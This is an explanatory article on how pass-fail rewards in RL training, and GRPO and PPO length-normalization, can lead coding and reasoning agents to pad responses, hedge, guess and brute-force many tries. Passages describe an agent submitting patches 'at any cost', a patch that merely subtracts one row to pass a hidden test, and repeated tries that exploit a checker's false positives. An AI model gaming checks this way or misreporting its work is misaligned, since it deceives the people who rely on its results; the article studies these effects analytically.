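# How pass-fail rewards lead trained AI agents to pad, hedge and use brute force

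## How agents are trained on pass-fail rewards

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and reading each result before choosing the next action. Developers train many such agents by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error. The agent attempts the same tasks repeatedly, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is often a pass-fail reward, where a checker, usually a program, tests the final result and returns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

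A pass-fail reward doesn't depend on how long the attempt was or how much of it was wasted, and a wrong answer gets the same 0 as no answer. An agent can therefore sometimes get more reward by writing more, listing more answers or trying more things than by looking for a short, careful solution. How often this happens depends on the task, the checker and the training method.

This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, introduced the term for training on mathematics problems and on instructions that a program can check. The model earned 10 points for a verifiably correct response and nothing otherwise. The approach is now common for coding agents too. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward for passing every test "a standard recipe" for training them.

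### One bug, from prompt to reward

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 7,249 tasks from public Python projects (*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). A task of this kind comes from DeepChem, a machine learning library for chemistry. The prompt contains a bug report from a user who built a dataset of ten rows, removed the first row and asked for the dataset's shape. The library still reported ten rows instead of nine.

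The agent gets this report, some general instructions and a copy of the code in a sandbox. On each turn it writes some reasoning and exactly one command, which might search for a term, open a file, replace a few lines or run a script. The environment then returns the output. The instructions recommend reproducing the error first and writing a fix that works beyond the cases in the report. The attempt ends when the agent runs `submit` or reaches the turn limit, which is 40 at first and 80 later in training.

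DeepChem stores a copy of its data pieces, and the function that replaces a piece did not clear that copy. The human developers fixed this by adding one line that clears it. To grade the agent's patch, the checker runs a test that was not in the prompt. The test creates ten random rows, drops the first and checks whether the library now reports nine. If it does, the reward is 1.

Where a task has several tests, the patch must pass them all. Xu and colleagues write the reward as a product,

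R = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ,

in which each o is 1 if that test passes and 0 if it fails. One failure makes the whole product zero, so a patch that passes 49 tests out of 50 earns as much as an empty one. Nothing arrives before the end either. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe such a signal as entirely sparse: the reward is zero at every step but the last.

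Training raised the success rate of Golubev and colleagues' model from 11% to 39% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. Roughly the first nine points of that gain came from a preliminary phase in which the model imitated its own successful attempts. The reward also penalized attempts that ran past ten turns, so it was not purely pass-fail.

### How GRPO turns passes into training

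A bare 1 says little about how good an attempt was, because on an easy task nearly every attempt passes. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, handles this by comparing each attempt with others at the same task. With eight attempts it goes like this:

1. The model attempts the task eight times. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
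2. The checker grades them. Suppose two pass and six fail, which gives the rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.
3. The average reward of the group is 2/8, or 0.25.
4. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus that average. A passing attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and a failing one 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.
5. Training makes every token (word piece) of the passing attempts more likely and every token of the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

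An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect from an attempt in progress. GRPO saves memory by omitting this model, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). But it needs more attempts per task, because it compares each attempt with the others in its group.

The original version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step some later versions leave out. For pass-fail rewards, this standard deviation is √(k(G−k))/G when k of G attempts pass (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). For two passes in eight attempts it is 0.433, so the division turns advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 into about +1.73 and −0.58.

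| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | After the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 and −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +1.00 and −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.38 and −2.65 |

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues for dropping the division by the standard deviation, because it gives extra weight to tasks where almost all attempts get the same result. With or without the division, if all eight attempts in a group pass, or all eight fail, every attempt has an advantage of zero. So when all eight pass, training reinforces neither an attempt that took five turns nor one that took forty.

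In step 5, every token in an attempt shares one advantage, so if a passing attempt contains the crucial edit and four pointless file listings, training strengthens the listings as much as the edit. Golubev and colleagues expect this to make updates noisy and inefficient. The noise alone shouldn't make agents more wasteful, because pointless listings also appear in failing attempts, where training weakens them, and over many groups the two effects should roughly cancel. For wasteful behaviour to grow steadily, it has to be more common in passing attempts than in failing ones, or the update rule has to treat long and short attempts differently.

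### Why developers like a pass-fail reward

The main alternative to a pass-fail reward is a reward model, a second model trained to predict how much people would like a response. The Chinese company DeepSeek decided against one when it trained its reasoning models on mathematics, code and logic. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives two reasons. In large-scale training, models tend to learn to get high scores from a reward model without doing the task well (reward hacking), and retraining the reward model to keep up takes a lot of computing. A test suite takes little computing to run, and its criterion is explicit. Its result also doesn't depend on how confident the prose sounds, which may affect a reward model's score. Liu and colleagues add that a reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on, a problem that does not arise with a fixed rule.

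Some experiments support this. In *Tulu 3*, adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward gave noisier results than using the verifiable reward alone, and worse results on grade-school mathematics. DeepSeek's first reasoning model went from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on a mathematics competition after training with little more than a reward for correct answers and another for the required format. DeepSeek deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained, hypothesizing that human ideas of good reasoning might hold the model back. These rewards are therefore appealing partly because they don't specify how the model should reach an answer.

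Pass-fail rewards can take work to set up, and they aren't always clear. Golubev and colleagues started with 21,336 tasks and kept about a third. They removed, among others, tasks that an agent could pass only by guessing a particular name in the code and tasks whose tests gave different results across 50 identical runs. A fixed rule also doesn't prevent all over-optimization. In *Tulu 3*, average scores across a wider set of benchmarks typically fell as training moved the model further from its starting point.

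### What the reward leaves out

Most obviously, a pass-fail reward doesn't measure how much work an attempt took. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* that about 21% of the commands run by a coding agent trained on test outcomes alone were duplicates. Some repetition is useful, such as rerunning a test after an edit. The figure shows that an agent can still repeat itself often after this kind of training, but not that the reward caused the unneeded repetition.

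A pass-fail reward also gives a wrong answer the same score as no answer. Suppose the agent working on DeepChem cannot find the bug. It earns 0 if it says so, but an average of 0.05 if it submits a patch with a 5% chance of being right. Golubev and colleagues write that their reward encourages the agent to submit a patch "at any cost", even when a solution is unlikely. They did not run an experiment to measure this, but the arithmetic supports it.

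Wu and colleagues point out that successful attempts can differ in how efficient they were, how targeted the fix is and how brittle it is. In the DeepChem task, for example, a patch could subtract one from the row count whenever someone replaces a piece of the data. It would pass the test, which removes exactly one row, but it would be wrong in every other case. That would be a false positive, a wrong result that the checker accepts. The instructions call for a general fix, but the reward measures generality only as far as the tests do. This task also lists no existing tests that must keep passing, so a patch that fixed the row count but broke another part of the library would still earn a reward of 1.

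*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that many different models can earn the maximum pass-fail reward. Let v(y) be 1 if output y passes and 0 if it fails, and let q(y) be the probability that the model produces y. The expected reward is the sum of q(y) × v(y) over all outputs, which equals the probability of a pass. Every distribution that puts all its weight on passing outputs therefore earns an expected reward of 1, and there are infinitely many such distributions whenever more than one output passes. A model that always writes DeepChem's one-line fix, a model that always writes a forty-line rewrite and a model that always subtracts one are all optimal. Dymetman is concerned with why trained models produce so few of the possible solutions, but the argument applies equally to length and generality because it doesn't depend on how the passing outputs differ.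 The reward alone therefore gives a short or general solution no advantage over any other that passes.

Passing outputs all earn the same reward, so something else has to determine which of them the model favours. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the base model, the model as it was before this training. Dymetman proves that as this penalty shrinks towards zero, the ideal solution approaches the base model with its failing outputs removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. In a toy case with five outputs, the base model gives the three that pass probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, which become 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The penalty thus favours passing outputs that the base model was already likely to write, which are concise only if the base model was concise. Real models may not reach this ideal. In a small simulation in which 9 of 27 possible sequences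 passed, a restricted model under a weak penalty put 97% of its probability on a single sequence. Some developers, including Liu and colleagues, drop the penalty altogether. Seemingly minor choices in the update rule, such as dividing the loss by the length of the response, can then matter more.

Dymetman establishes that pass-fail rewards do not favour one solution over another when both pass equally often. This does not prove that such rewards produce bloated work. However, they do favour extra text or extra tries when these raise the chance of a pass.

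### Names for the behaviours

Several different things can go by the name of "doing too much", and they do not all have the same remedy.

- Volume is how much an agent puts into one attempt: words, candidate answers, tool calls or tries. An attempt with forty commands has more volume than one with six.
- Precision is the share of what the agent produces that is correct or needed. If a patch changes ten lines and the bug required one, its precision is a tenth.
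- Padding is output that does not raise the chance of a correct result, such as printing the same unchanged file three times.
- Hedging is covering uncertainty by submitting several incompatible answers, as in "nine rows, or possibly ten". Openly saying "I am not sure" does not count.
- Guessing is giving one poorly supported answer where the agent could have said that it does not know, for instance by editing the first plausible function without having found the bug.
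- Brute force is trying or listing possibilities one by one instead of working out the answer or the general rule, like testing every whole number up to a million to solve an equation.

Whether an agent's work is padding depends on its effect on the result, not its length. A hard bug may need forty commands, and a long calculation that catches an error isn't padding. This effect is often hard to judge from reading a single attempt.

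All of this is separate from a better-known problem, the length bias of reward models trained on human preferences. Those reward models learn to score longer responses higher, so a model trained against them learns to write at length. Pan and colleagues list length bias among the recurrent failures of reward design. DeepSeek had to deal with it in the last stage of training, where it used a reward model for general helpfulness, trained on preferences from another language model rather than from people. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers chose the 66,000 training pairs so that preferred and rejected responses had comparable lengths. Matching lengths addresses a reward model's bias, but it would not help with a test suite, which already awards no points for length and gives the forty-line rewrite the same 1 as the one-line fix.

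## When a prize for passing favours volume over precision

A small model shows when extra volume raises the chance of a pass, and what happens to the value of precision as volume grows.

### A model of repeated tries

Suppose that an agent makes n tries at a task within one attempt. Each try passes with probability q, independently of the others, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if at least one of them passes. All n tries fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of earning the reward is

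P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

This is only an illustration, because real tries are rarely independent. But it separates the agent's volume, n, from its precision, q, which is the share of its tries that are right on average.

If each try has a probability q = 0.2 of passing, at least one of five tries passes 67% of the time, and at least one of ten passes 89% of the time. By making ten tries, an agent that is wrong four times out of five can earn the reward nearly as often as a very careful one.

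An extra try changes the outcome only if the earlier n tries all failed and this one passes. The probability of that is q(1 − q)ⁿ, which is also the amount the try adds to the expected reward. If each try carries a penalty of 0.02, the agent should make the eleventh, which adds 0.021, but not the twelfth, which adds 0.017. A pure pass-fail reward has no such penalty, so each extra try adds a little and the agent never has a reason to stop. Only an outside limit, such as a cap on turns, ends the search.

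The value of precision changes differently as the number of tries grows. A small rise in q raises P by n(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ times as much. One extra percentage point of precision adds one point to the agent's pass rate with one try, about two points with four or five, and only 0.05 points with thirty.

| Tries made (q = 0.2) | Chance of a pass | Value of one more try | Value of precision, per unit of q |
|---|---|---|---|
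| 1 | 20% | 0.160 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.066 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.021 | 1.34 |
| 30 | 99.9% | 0.0002 | 0.05 |

A moderate number of tries makes precision more valuable, because a better method improves every try. But a large number makes up for a lack of precision, so in this example precision is worth less to an agent with thirteen or more tries than to an agent with only one.

The value of the next try falls even faster, though. After ten tries, an eleventh adds only as much as raising q by 1.6 percentage points, so even a slight improvement in method may be the better choice. Once the tries already made have brought P close to 1, more precision and more tries both add almost nothing.

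How strongly the prize favours volume over precision depends on the penalty for each try. An agent that doubles its precision from 0.2 to 0.4 gains 0.2 in expected reward if it may make only one try. If it may make more, at a penalty of 0.02 each, doubling its precision cuts its tries from eleven to six and raises its expected reward after penalties from 0.69 to 0.83, a gain of 0.14. With unlimited tries and no penalty, it gains nothing, because it would eventually pass at either precision.

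### When extra tries count

The formula assumes that one good try is enough, however many bad ones surround it. This is true if the checker accepts several candidates as long as one is right, or if the agent can test its tries and submit one that works. Otherwise, more tries may not help. An agent that writes ten patches, cannot tell them apart and submits one at random still passes 20% of the time.

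Coding agents are often somewhere in between. The agent in the DeepChem task can't see the hidden test, but it can write a script that removes a row and prints the shape. Suppose that such a script accepts every correct patch and also a fraction f of the wrong ones. If the agent submits the first patch that its script accepts, that patch is correct with probability

q / (q + (1 − q)f).

With q = 0.2 and f = 0.1, this is 71%, and more tries don't raise it. With f = 0.5, it is only 33%. The quality of the agent's own test therefore limits how much the agent can gain from more tries.

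Testing also affects how many tries the agent makes. The figure of 11 applies when the agent commits to a number in advance. If it sees each result, it can stop at the first success. After a failure, the next try still has a 0.2 chance of passing and a penalty of 0.02, so the agent should carry on. It always passes eventually and needs five tries on average, so feedback here reduces the number of tries and raises the chance of success.

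Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2026), in *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, find a similar effect of feedback in contests where success is all or nothing. The combination of prize rule and feedback that draws the most total effort hides successes at first, so contestants keep working even if they have already succeeded. Later it reveals successes immediately, and contestants work only until they succeed. A developer who wants less wasted work has the opposite aim, which is a reason to let the agent see its results early.

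Extra tries help much less when they share a flaw. Suppose that the agent's approach suits half of all tasks, where each try passes 40% of the time, and never works on the other half. A single try passes 20% of the time on average, but at least one of ten tries passes only 50% of the time, compared with 89% if the tries were independent. If each try carries a penalty of 0.02, and the agent tests its tries but doesn't know which kind of task it has, it should give up after six failures, because by then the task is very probably hopeless. With no penalty, it has no reason to give up, so it makes the most tries on the hopeless tasks.

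An agent might earn the reward even on impossible tasks. If the checker wrongly accepts 2% of bad tries and the agent can submit as many as it likes, fifty tries at an impossible task will earn the reward through a false positive 64% of the time.

### Rivals turn tries into lottery tickets

In many competitions the prize goes to the best entry, so passing isn't enough. *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1996) models research tournaments in which firms compete to produce the best innovation. Each firm pays for a number of draws, which one can think of as prototypes of random quality, and enters its best one.

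Suppose firm A makes three draws, firm B six and firm C one. All ten come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. Firm A therefore wins with probability 3/10, firm B with 6/10 and firm C with 1/10. In general, a firm with nᵢ draws out of a total of S wins with probability nᵢ/S. Formally, F(x) is the probability that a draw is worse than x, and f(x) is its density. Firm i's best draw has density nᵢF(x)^(nᵢ − 1)f(x), and all rival draws are worse than x with probability F(x)^(S − nᵢ). The product of these two expressions integrates to nᵢ/S.

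Each draw thus works like a lottery ticket, and the shape of the quality distribution doesn't affect a firm's chance of winning. A firm can still gain by improving its own draws. If one careful draw is as good as the best of three ordinary ones, it counts as three tickets, so five careful draws beat ten ordinary ones 60% of the time. But precision is then only another way to get tickets, and it is worthwhile if a careful draw costs less than three ordinary ones.

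The same formula defines the Tullock contest, a standard economic model of competition for a prize, in which each contestant's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, connect these models formally. To find how many draws a contestant makes, let the prize be V, the cost per draw c, the contestant's own draws x and its rivals' combined draws y. Its expected profit is

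V·x/(x + y) − c·x.

It should add draws until the gain from another one, V·y/(x + y)², has fallen to c. If all N contestants are alike, then y = (N − 1)x, and solving for x gives

x = V(N − 1)/(N²c).

With a prize of 1 and a cost of 0.02 per draw, the equilibrium looks like this:

| Contestants | Draws each | Draws in total | Share of the prize spent on draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 25 | 50% |
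| 5 | 8 | 40 | 80% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 45 | 90% |

As the cost per draw approaches zero, the number of draws grows without limit. Most of these draws only offset other contestants' draws. If two contestants both cut their draws from twelve to one, each would still win half the time.

Contestants in this model choose their number of draws in advance. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) instead lets them draw one at a time and decide after each result whether to continue. With no limit on draws, each contestant continues until it gets a draw in the top Nc/V of the distribution. For two contestants in the example above, this is the top 4%. On average, each needs 25 draws to reach it, twice the number in the Tullock contest, and their combined spending equals the value of the prize.

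Seeing the results therefore increases volume when there is a rival, whereas it reduced the lone agent's tries from 11 to an average of five. The lone agent can stop as soon as it passes, but an agent with a rival can't be certain that any ordinary draw is good enough. Ozdenoren and Erkurt find that contestants use all their draws if the draws are free but limited in number and each contestant can keep their best one.

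### Fees, standards and exclusion

An organizer can reduce volume by charging for each submission. In the Tullock equilibrium, doubling the cost per draw halves the number of draws. Penalizing an agent for each tool call applies the same idea. A fixed entry fee influences who takes part but not how much each participant does, because once a contestant has paid it, the fee no longer affects whether another draw is worthwhile.

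Excluding contestants reduces the total number of draws but increases the number each remaining contestant makes. Going from ten contestants to two cuts the total from 45 draws to 25 but raises each contestant's draws from 4.5 to 12.5. High costs can also exclude a contestant without any rule. Under Fullerton and McAfee's entry condition, if two contestants pay 0.02 per draw, a third who would pay 0.04 or more makes no draws.

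Fullerton and McAfee show that, for a wide range of cost patterns, two contestants are the cheapest way to get a given amount of research. The case of equal costs is easy to work out. Suppose that a sponsor wants Z draws in total. The equilibrium formula implies a prize of V = ZcN/(N − 1). Each contestant then expects a profit of V/N², minus any fixed cost γ of taking part, and the sponsor can collect this profit as an entry fee. The sponsor's net cost is

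V − N(V/N² − γ) = Zc + Nγ.

The sponsor pays for the draws plus a fixed cost per contestant, so it should have as few contestants as possible. It needs at least two, because a lone contestant would win with a single draw of any quality.

This advice assumes that contestants can make unlimited draws. When the number is limited, Ozdenoren and Erkurt find that a larger field can be better if the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extremely good draws are not too rare. If draws also take few resources, and contestants can go back to an earlier one, adding a rival makes everyone search for longer until the field is large enough that the effect reverses.

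A minimum standard brings the contest back to the model of repeated tries. Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024), in *Tournaments with a Standard*, study contests in which an entry must reach a certain level to win anything. If q is the chance that a draw reaches this level, contestant i wins with probability

(nᵢ/S) × [1 − (1 − q)ˢ].

The first factor is the contestant's share of the tickets, and the bracket is the chance that at least one of the S draws is good enough. With a single contestant, the share is 1 and the expression reduces to the formula for P, so a pass-fail task is a contest with a standard and no rivals.

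Drugov and colleagues calculate which standard produces the most effort. With two contestants, the best standard increases each one's effort by about 14% compared with no standard and leaves a 14% chance that nobody wins. With five contestants, the gain is below 0.2% because rivalry already provides almost all the motivation.

The number of tries a lone agent makes depends on the passing standard. A stricter checker lowers q, which can increase the number of tries before it discourages them. At 0.02 per try, an agent that commits in advance to a number of tries makes 5 if q is 0.5, 11 if q is 0.2 and 18 if q is 0.05, but none once q is below 0.02. If tries are free, even a very strict checker doesn't discourage them.

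### Work that raises the score and work that matters

So far we have treated every attempt as the same kind of work. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several parts, where the employer can measure only some of them. If the parts compete for the same time, paying more for the measured part draws effort away from the rest, and a flat wage can be better than a strong incentive. For example, a teacher paid by test scores may neglect whatever the test leaves out. Similarly, a reward based on tests gives a coding agent no reason to write readable code.

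*Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) studies this problem in contests. In its model, each contestant divides effort between creative and mechanistic work. In a machine learning competition, creative work might mean designing a new input variable from knowledge of the subject, and mechanistic work might mean trying many settings of a standard method. Both raise the score. Creative work raises it more for abler contestants, while mechanistic work raises it equally for everyone and becomes more productive as AI tools improve. The organizer wants creative work but sees only the score.

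Qiu and colleagues compare each contestant with the same person working without rivals, who still benefits from a higher score. Competition leads the weakest contestants to add mechanistic effort but no creative effort, because creative work gains them so little that another hour of tuning is still better. More able contestants add creative effort too. But if the tools become productive enough, even the most able rely on mechanistic work alone, and nobody can tell from the scores who is more able.

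To test parts of this, Qiu and colleagues collected nearly 1,500 scripts from 28 competitions on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests. A language model split the scripts into separate techniques and labelled each one creative or mechanistic. A technique counted as mechanistic if any data scientist would use it by default as a first step on the same dataset, without knowing anything about the competition.

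The average script contained 13.2 mechanistic (brute-force) techniques and 0.9 creative ones. Contestants whom Kaggle ranks as experts used 1.87 creative techniques on average, against 0.85 for the others. Within the same competition, this gap shrank to 0.41, and experts and non-experts used almost the same number of mechanistic techniques. For non-experts, each additional creative technique was associated with a score about 0.86 percentage points higher, compared with only 0.05 points for each additional mechanistic technique.

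This evidence fits the model's assumptions but is a weak test of its main claim. Every contestant had rivals, so without a comparison group of people working alone, the data can't show that competition caused the mechanistic work. The labels are also uncertain, because a stronger language model confirmed only 63% of the first language model's "creative" labels. Only about 3% of the entries came with public code, and the people who share code may not be typical. The competitions took place between 2010 and 2021, before today's coding models.

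In the model, steeper prizes also help, which seems to contradict Holmström and Milgrom's advice. Larger gaps between the ranks make everyone aim for a higher score. Mechanistic work has diminishing returns, so more contestants reach the point where some creative work is worthwhile. Steeper prizes only help if creative work raises the score. If tests don't measure readability at all, no prize for passing them will improve it. Contestants who still do no creative work respond to steeper prizes with more mechanistic work, if they respond at all.

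One set of prizes counts as "steeper" than another here only if every gap between neighbouring ranks is at least as large. If last place gets nothing, a steeper set always costs more in total, so the result is partly that bigger prizes help. The result doesn't imply that giving the whole budget to the winner is better than dividing it. In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's contest with unlimited draws, the division of a fixed budget among the upper ranks makes no difference when last place gets nothing. Qiu and colleagues prove their result but do not test it on the Kaggle data.

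A pass-fail reward has no ranks, so this remedy has no direct counterpart. A bigger reward for passing could even make the problem worse. In the model of repeated tries, doubling the reward while keeping the penalty per try at 0.02 increases the number of tries from 11 to 14.

### Whether GRPO is a contest

GRPO compares each attempt with others at the same task, and a pass earns a larger advantage when fewer of the others pass. This can make it look like a contest in which attempts gain from each other's failures.

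This impression is wrong for an ordinary pass-fail reward. In a group of eight attempts, one attempt could make either one try or five. The rewards of the other seven don't depend on this choice, so on average they lower its advantage by the same amount either way. However well the others do, making five tries instead of one raises the attempt's expected advantage by 7/8 of the increase in its chance of passing, or about 0.41 with q = 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how strongly each task counts, but the expected push on each task is still towards a higher pass rate.

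Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, identify when comparing an attempt with its group does matter. If an attempt's reward depends only on that attempt, subtracting the group average reduces noise without changing the direction of the expected update. Subtracting it can change the direction if the reward also depends on the other attempts, because each attempt can then affect the others' rewards. They prove that, for a group of K attempts, the expected update is then proportional to an attempt's effect on its own reward minus 1/(K − 1) times its effect on the combined reward of the others. In a group of eight, training therefore credits an attempt with one seventh of any reduction it causes in the combined reward of the other seven.

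The paper's examples are mostly rewards for diversity, which score an attempt higher for differing from the rest of its group. In one experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model answered survey questions as a random adult from a given country, and the reward was meant to make its answers match the real distribution of opinion. Training with GRPO in groups of two pushed the model towards the most common answer and raised its error from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method that credits each attempt with its full effect on the group reduced the error to 0.08.

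In another experiment, the reward combined quality with diversity. When asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the model trained with GRPO answered 23 in seven of ten samples, while the model trained with the corrected method named six different primes. The tournament effect can therefore be large, but it comes from the reward, not from GRPO's comparison alone. A length penalty measured against the shortest correct attempt in the group would also create a tournament by the same definition.

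An ordinary pass-fail reward judges each attempt against a fixed standard, so all eight attempts can pass, and each then gets the full reward of 1. This corresponds to the case Drugov and colleagues describe, in which everyone who meets the standard gets an equal prize. There is effectively no competition in that case, and individual bonuses would work just as well.

The eight attempts also don't count as eight tries in the model's sense, because the checker grades each one separately. If a developer instead gave every attempt in the group the same reward whenever any of them passed, all the advantages would be zero, and the agent would learn nothing from that group under GRPO.

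Much of contest theory thus doesn't apply to this kind of training. Draws don't work as lottery tickets, and excluding rivals has no equivalent. The results for a lone contestant do apply, including the value of another try, the effect of a stricter standard and the limits that an unreliable self-test imposes. Part of Qiu and colleagues' model also applies. Even without rivals, the weakest people in it put all their effort into mechanistic work, because that is how they can raise the score with the least effort. Qiu and colleagues mention the race to develop language models as an example of a contest, but that race is between the companies that train the models, not between attempts in a training group.

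### Selection without a plan

Contest theory usually describes people who weigh effort against the prize and choose a strategy, but a model in training can come to favour volume without doing either. Suppose it makes one try in 90% of its attempts and five tries in the other 10%, for no particular reason, and can test each try. With q = 0.2, one-try attempts pass 20% of the time and five-try attempts pass 67% of the time, for an overall pass rate of about 25%. In a large group, the expected advantage is about −0.05 for a one-try attempt and +0.43 for a five-try attempt. Training therefore makes five-try attempts more likely, whether or not the model represents the reward.

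Biologists use similar mathematics to describe natural selection, where a trait can spread without any organism intending it. Gao and colleagues liken GRPO, when rewards depend on the group, to selection in small populations, which can favour traits that harm rivals. Harming others brings no gain under ordinary pass-fail rewards, but training still works like natural selection in favouring whatever passes more often.

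The pressure to make more tries weakens as the number of tries grows. Going from one try to five adds 47 percentage points to the pass rate, while going from 20 to 40 adds about one. At 20 tries, all eight attempts pass in about 91% of groups, and those groups have no effect on training. The pressure lasts longer on hard tasks. If q is only 0.02, going from 20 tries to 40 still raises the pass rate from 33% to 55%.

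Selection also works only on differences that already occur between attempts. If the model never makes a second try, training can't reinforce longer attempts. If its attempts also vary in precision, training reinforces the more precise ones too, and whether volume or precision grows faster depends partly on how easily the model can change each. Repeating a try with small changes may be easier to learn than finding a better method, but the reward doesn't determine which is easier.

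## Why responses grow when length costs nothing

DeepSeek rewarded its first reasoning model for little more than correct answers, and the model's responses kept getting longer during training. Many researchers took this as a sign of better reasoning, and some of it probably was. Extra steps or checks that make an answer more likely to pass become more common during training, just as extra tries do. But Liu and colleagues argue that part of the growth may come from how the training update is calculated, which can add padding to responses.

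### How GRPO weighs long and short attempts

The original version of GRPO divides each attempt's advantage by the number of tokens in that attempt. In the earlier group of eight attempts, where two passed, the advantage was +0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure. Each token in a failing attempt of 500 tokens therefore gets a weight of −0.0005, while each token in a failing attempt of 5,000 tokens gets only −0.00005.

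| Attempt | Length in tokens | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight per token with a fixed divisor of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 500 | +0.0015 | +0.00015 |
| Pass | 5,000 | +0.00015 | +0.00015 |
| Failure | 500 | −0.0005 | −0.00005 |
| Failure | 5,000 | −0.00005 | −0.00005 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the incorrect ones.

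It helps to follow a single choice. Suppose that after 500 tokens the model can either stop or write another 4,500 tokens that don't affect the result. If the attempt has already gone wrong, stopping gets a weight of −0.0005 and continuing gets −0.00005, so training makes continuing relatively more likely. If the attempt is on course to pass, stopping gets +0.0015 and continuing only +0.00015, so training favours stopping. And if nothing written so far is related to the outcome, the attempt passes a quarter of the time and the average weight for stopping is

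0.25 × 0.0015 − 0.75 × 0.0005 = 0.

The average for continuing is also zero, so the division favours padding only in attempts that already contain signs of failure and discourages it in attempts that are going well. Average length can still rise, because a failing response can grow by more than a successful one can shrink.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that a longer response also has more tokens to add up, so its total weight doesn't shrink. They are right about the total, but the model chooses to stop or continue at a single token, and that token's weight does shrink.

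Their own explanation is based on the end marker, the special token with which a model finishes a response. Training makes every token of a failing attempt less likely, including the end marker, which favours writing past that point. After a pass, training makes the end marker more likely there. But the other tokens of the failing attempt also become less likely, which raises the probability of every alternative to them, including stopping earlier. We therefore can't tell from the end marker alone whether responses will get longer or shorter.

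### Removing the division

Liu and colleagues call their correction Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, and no longer divides by the standard deviation. As the last column of the table shows, a token's weight then depends only on whether the attempt passed, so on average training neither encourages nor discourages text that leaves the pass rate unchanged.

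Liu and colleagues compared the two rules by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on high-school competition mathematics with a pass-fail reward. Responses grew longer under both rules while the reward was rising, which suggests that some of the extra text was useful. With GRPO, they kept growing after the gains in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this later growth. It also made incorrect responses much shorter on five mathematics benchmarks without reducing accuracy.

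That pattern fits the arithmetic, which implies that the division mainly lengthens failed responses. But the experiment doesn't fully isolate that division's effect, because Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once.

The problem extends beyond GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of the older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and found that all five divide by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from an earlier stage of training, where it is harmless because every text has the same length.

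Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, attribute the growth to this division combined with equal credit for every token. But the bias comes from the division, because equal credit by itself only makes training noisier.

### The argument about PPO

PPO uses its second model's predictions to estimate a separate advantage for each token. A setting called λ controls how far back the final reward reaches: a token k steps before the end receives λᵏ of it. At the common value of 0.95, these shares add up to about 20 times the final reward, because 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, and they do so for any long response. If the code then averages over all T tokens, the average per token is roughly

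20R/T,

where R is the final reward minus what the second model predicted just before the end. With R = −0.5, this comes to −0.02 for a response of 500 tokens and −0.002 for one of 5,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer responses when rewards are negative and shorter ones when they are positive. As with GRPO, the result depends on averaging over the length of the response.

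To test it, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every attempt earned −0.5. As responses grew, the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, fell. The falling loss is weak evidence, because the formula gives longer responses a smaller loss whatever made them longer. The growth itself is stronger evidence, because no attempt passed, so the extra reasoning can't have become more common by earning passes.

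However, Fatemi and colleagues' PPO runs used three reward levels rather than a pass-fail reward: 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a response with no answer in the required format. When they trained with GRPO on four unsolvable problems and gave failures a reward of 0, responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens instead of growing. All the attempts in a group failed, so every advantage was zero and only the penalty for moving away from the base model still affected training. Responses probably shrank because shorter ones incur less of that penalty. Whether a task that is too hard lengthens or shortens responses can therefore depend on the reward.

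### GSPO and token-level losses

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) is a variant of GRPO that developers use to make training more stable. Both methods use clipping to limit how far one update can move the model: they ignore anything whose probability has already changed too much. GRPO clips individual tokens, while GSPO clips entire responses.

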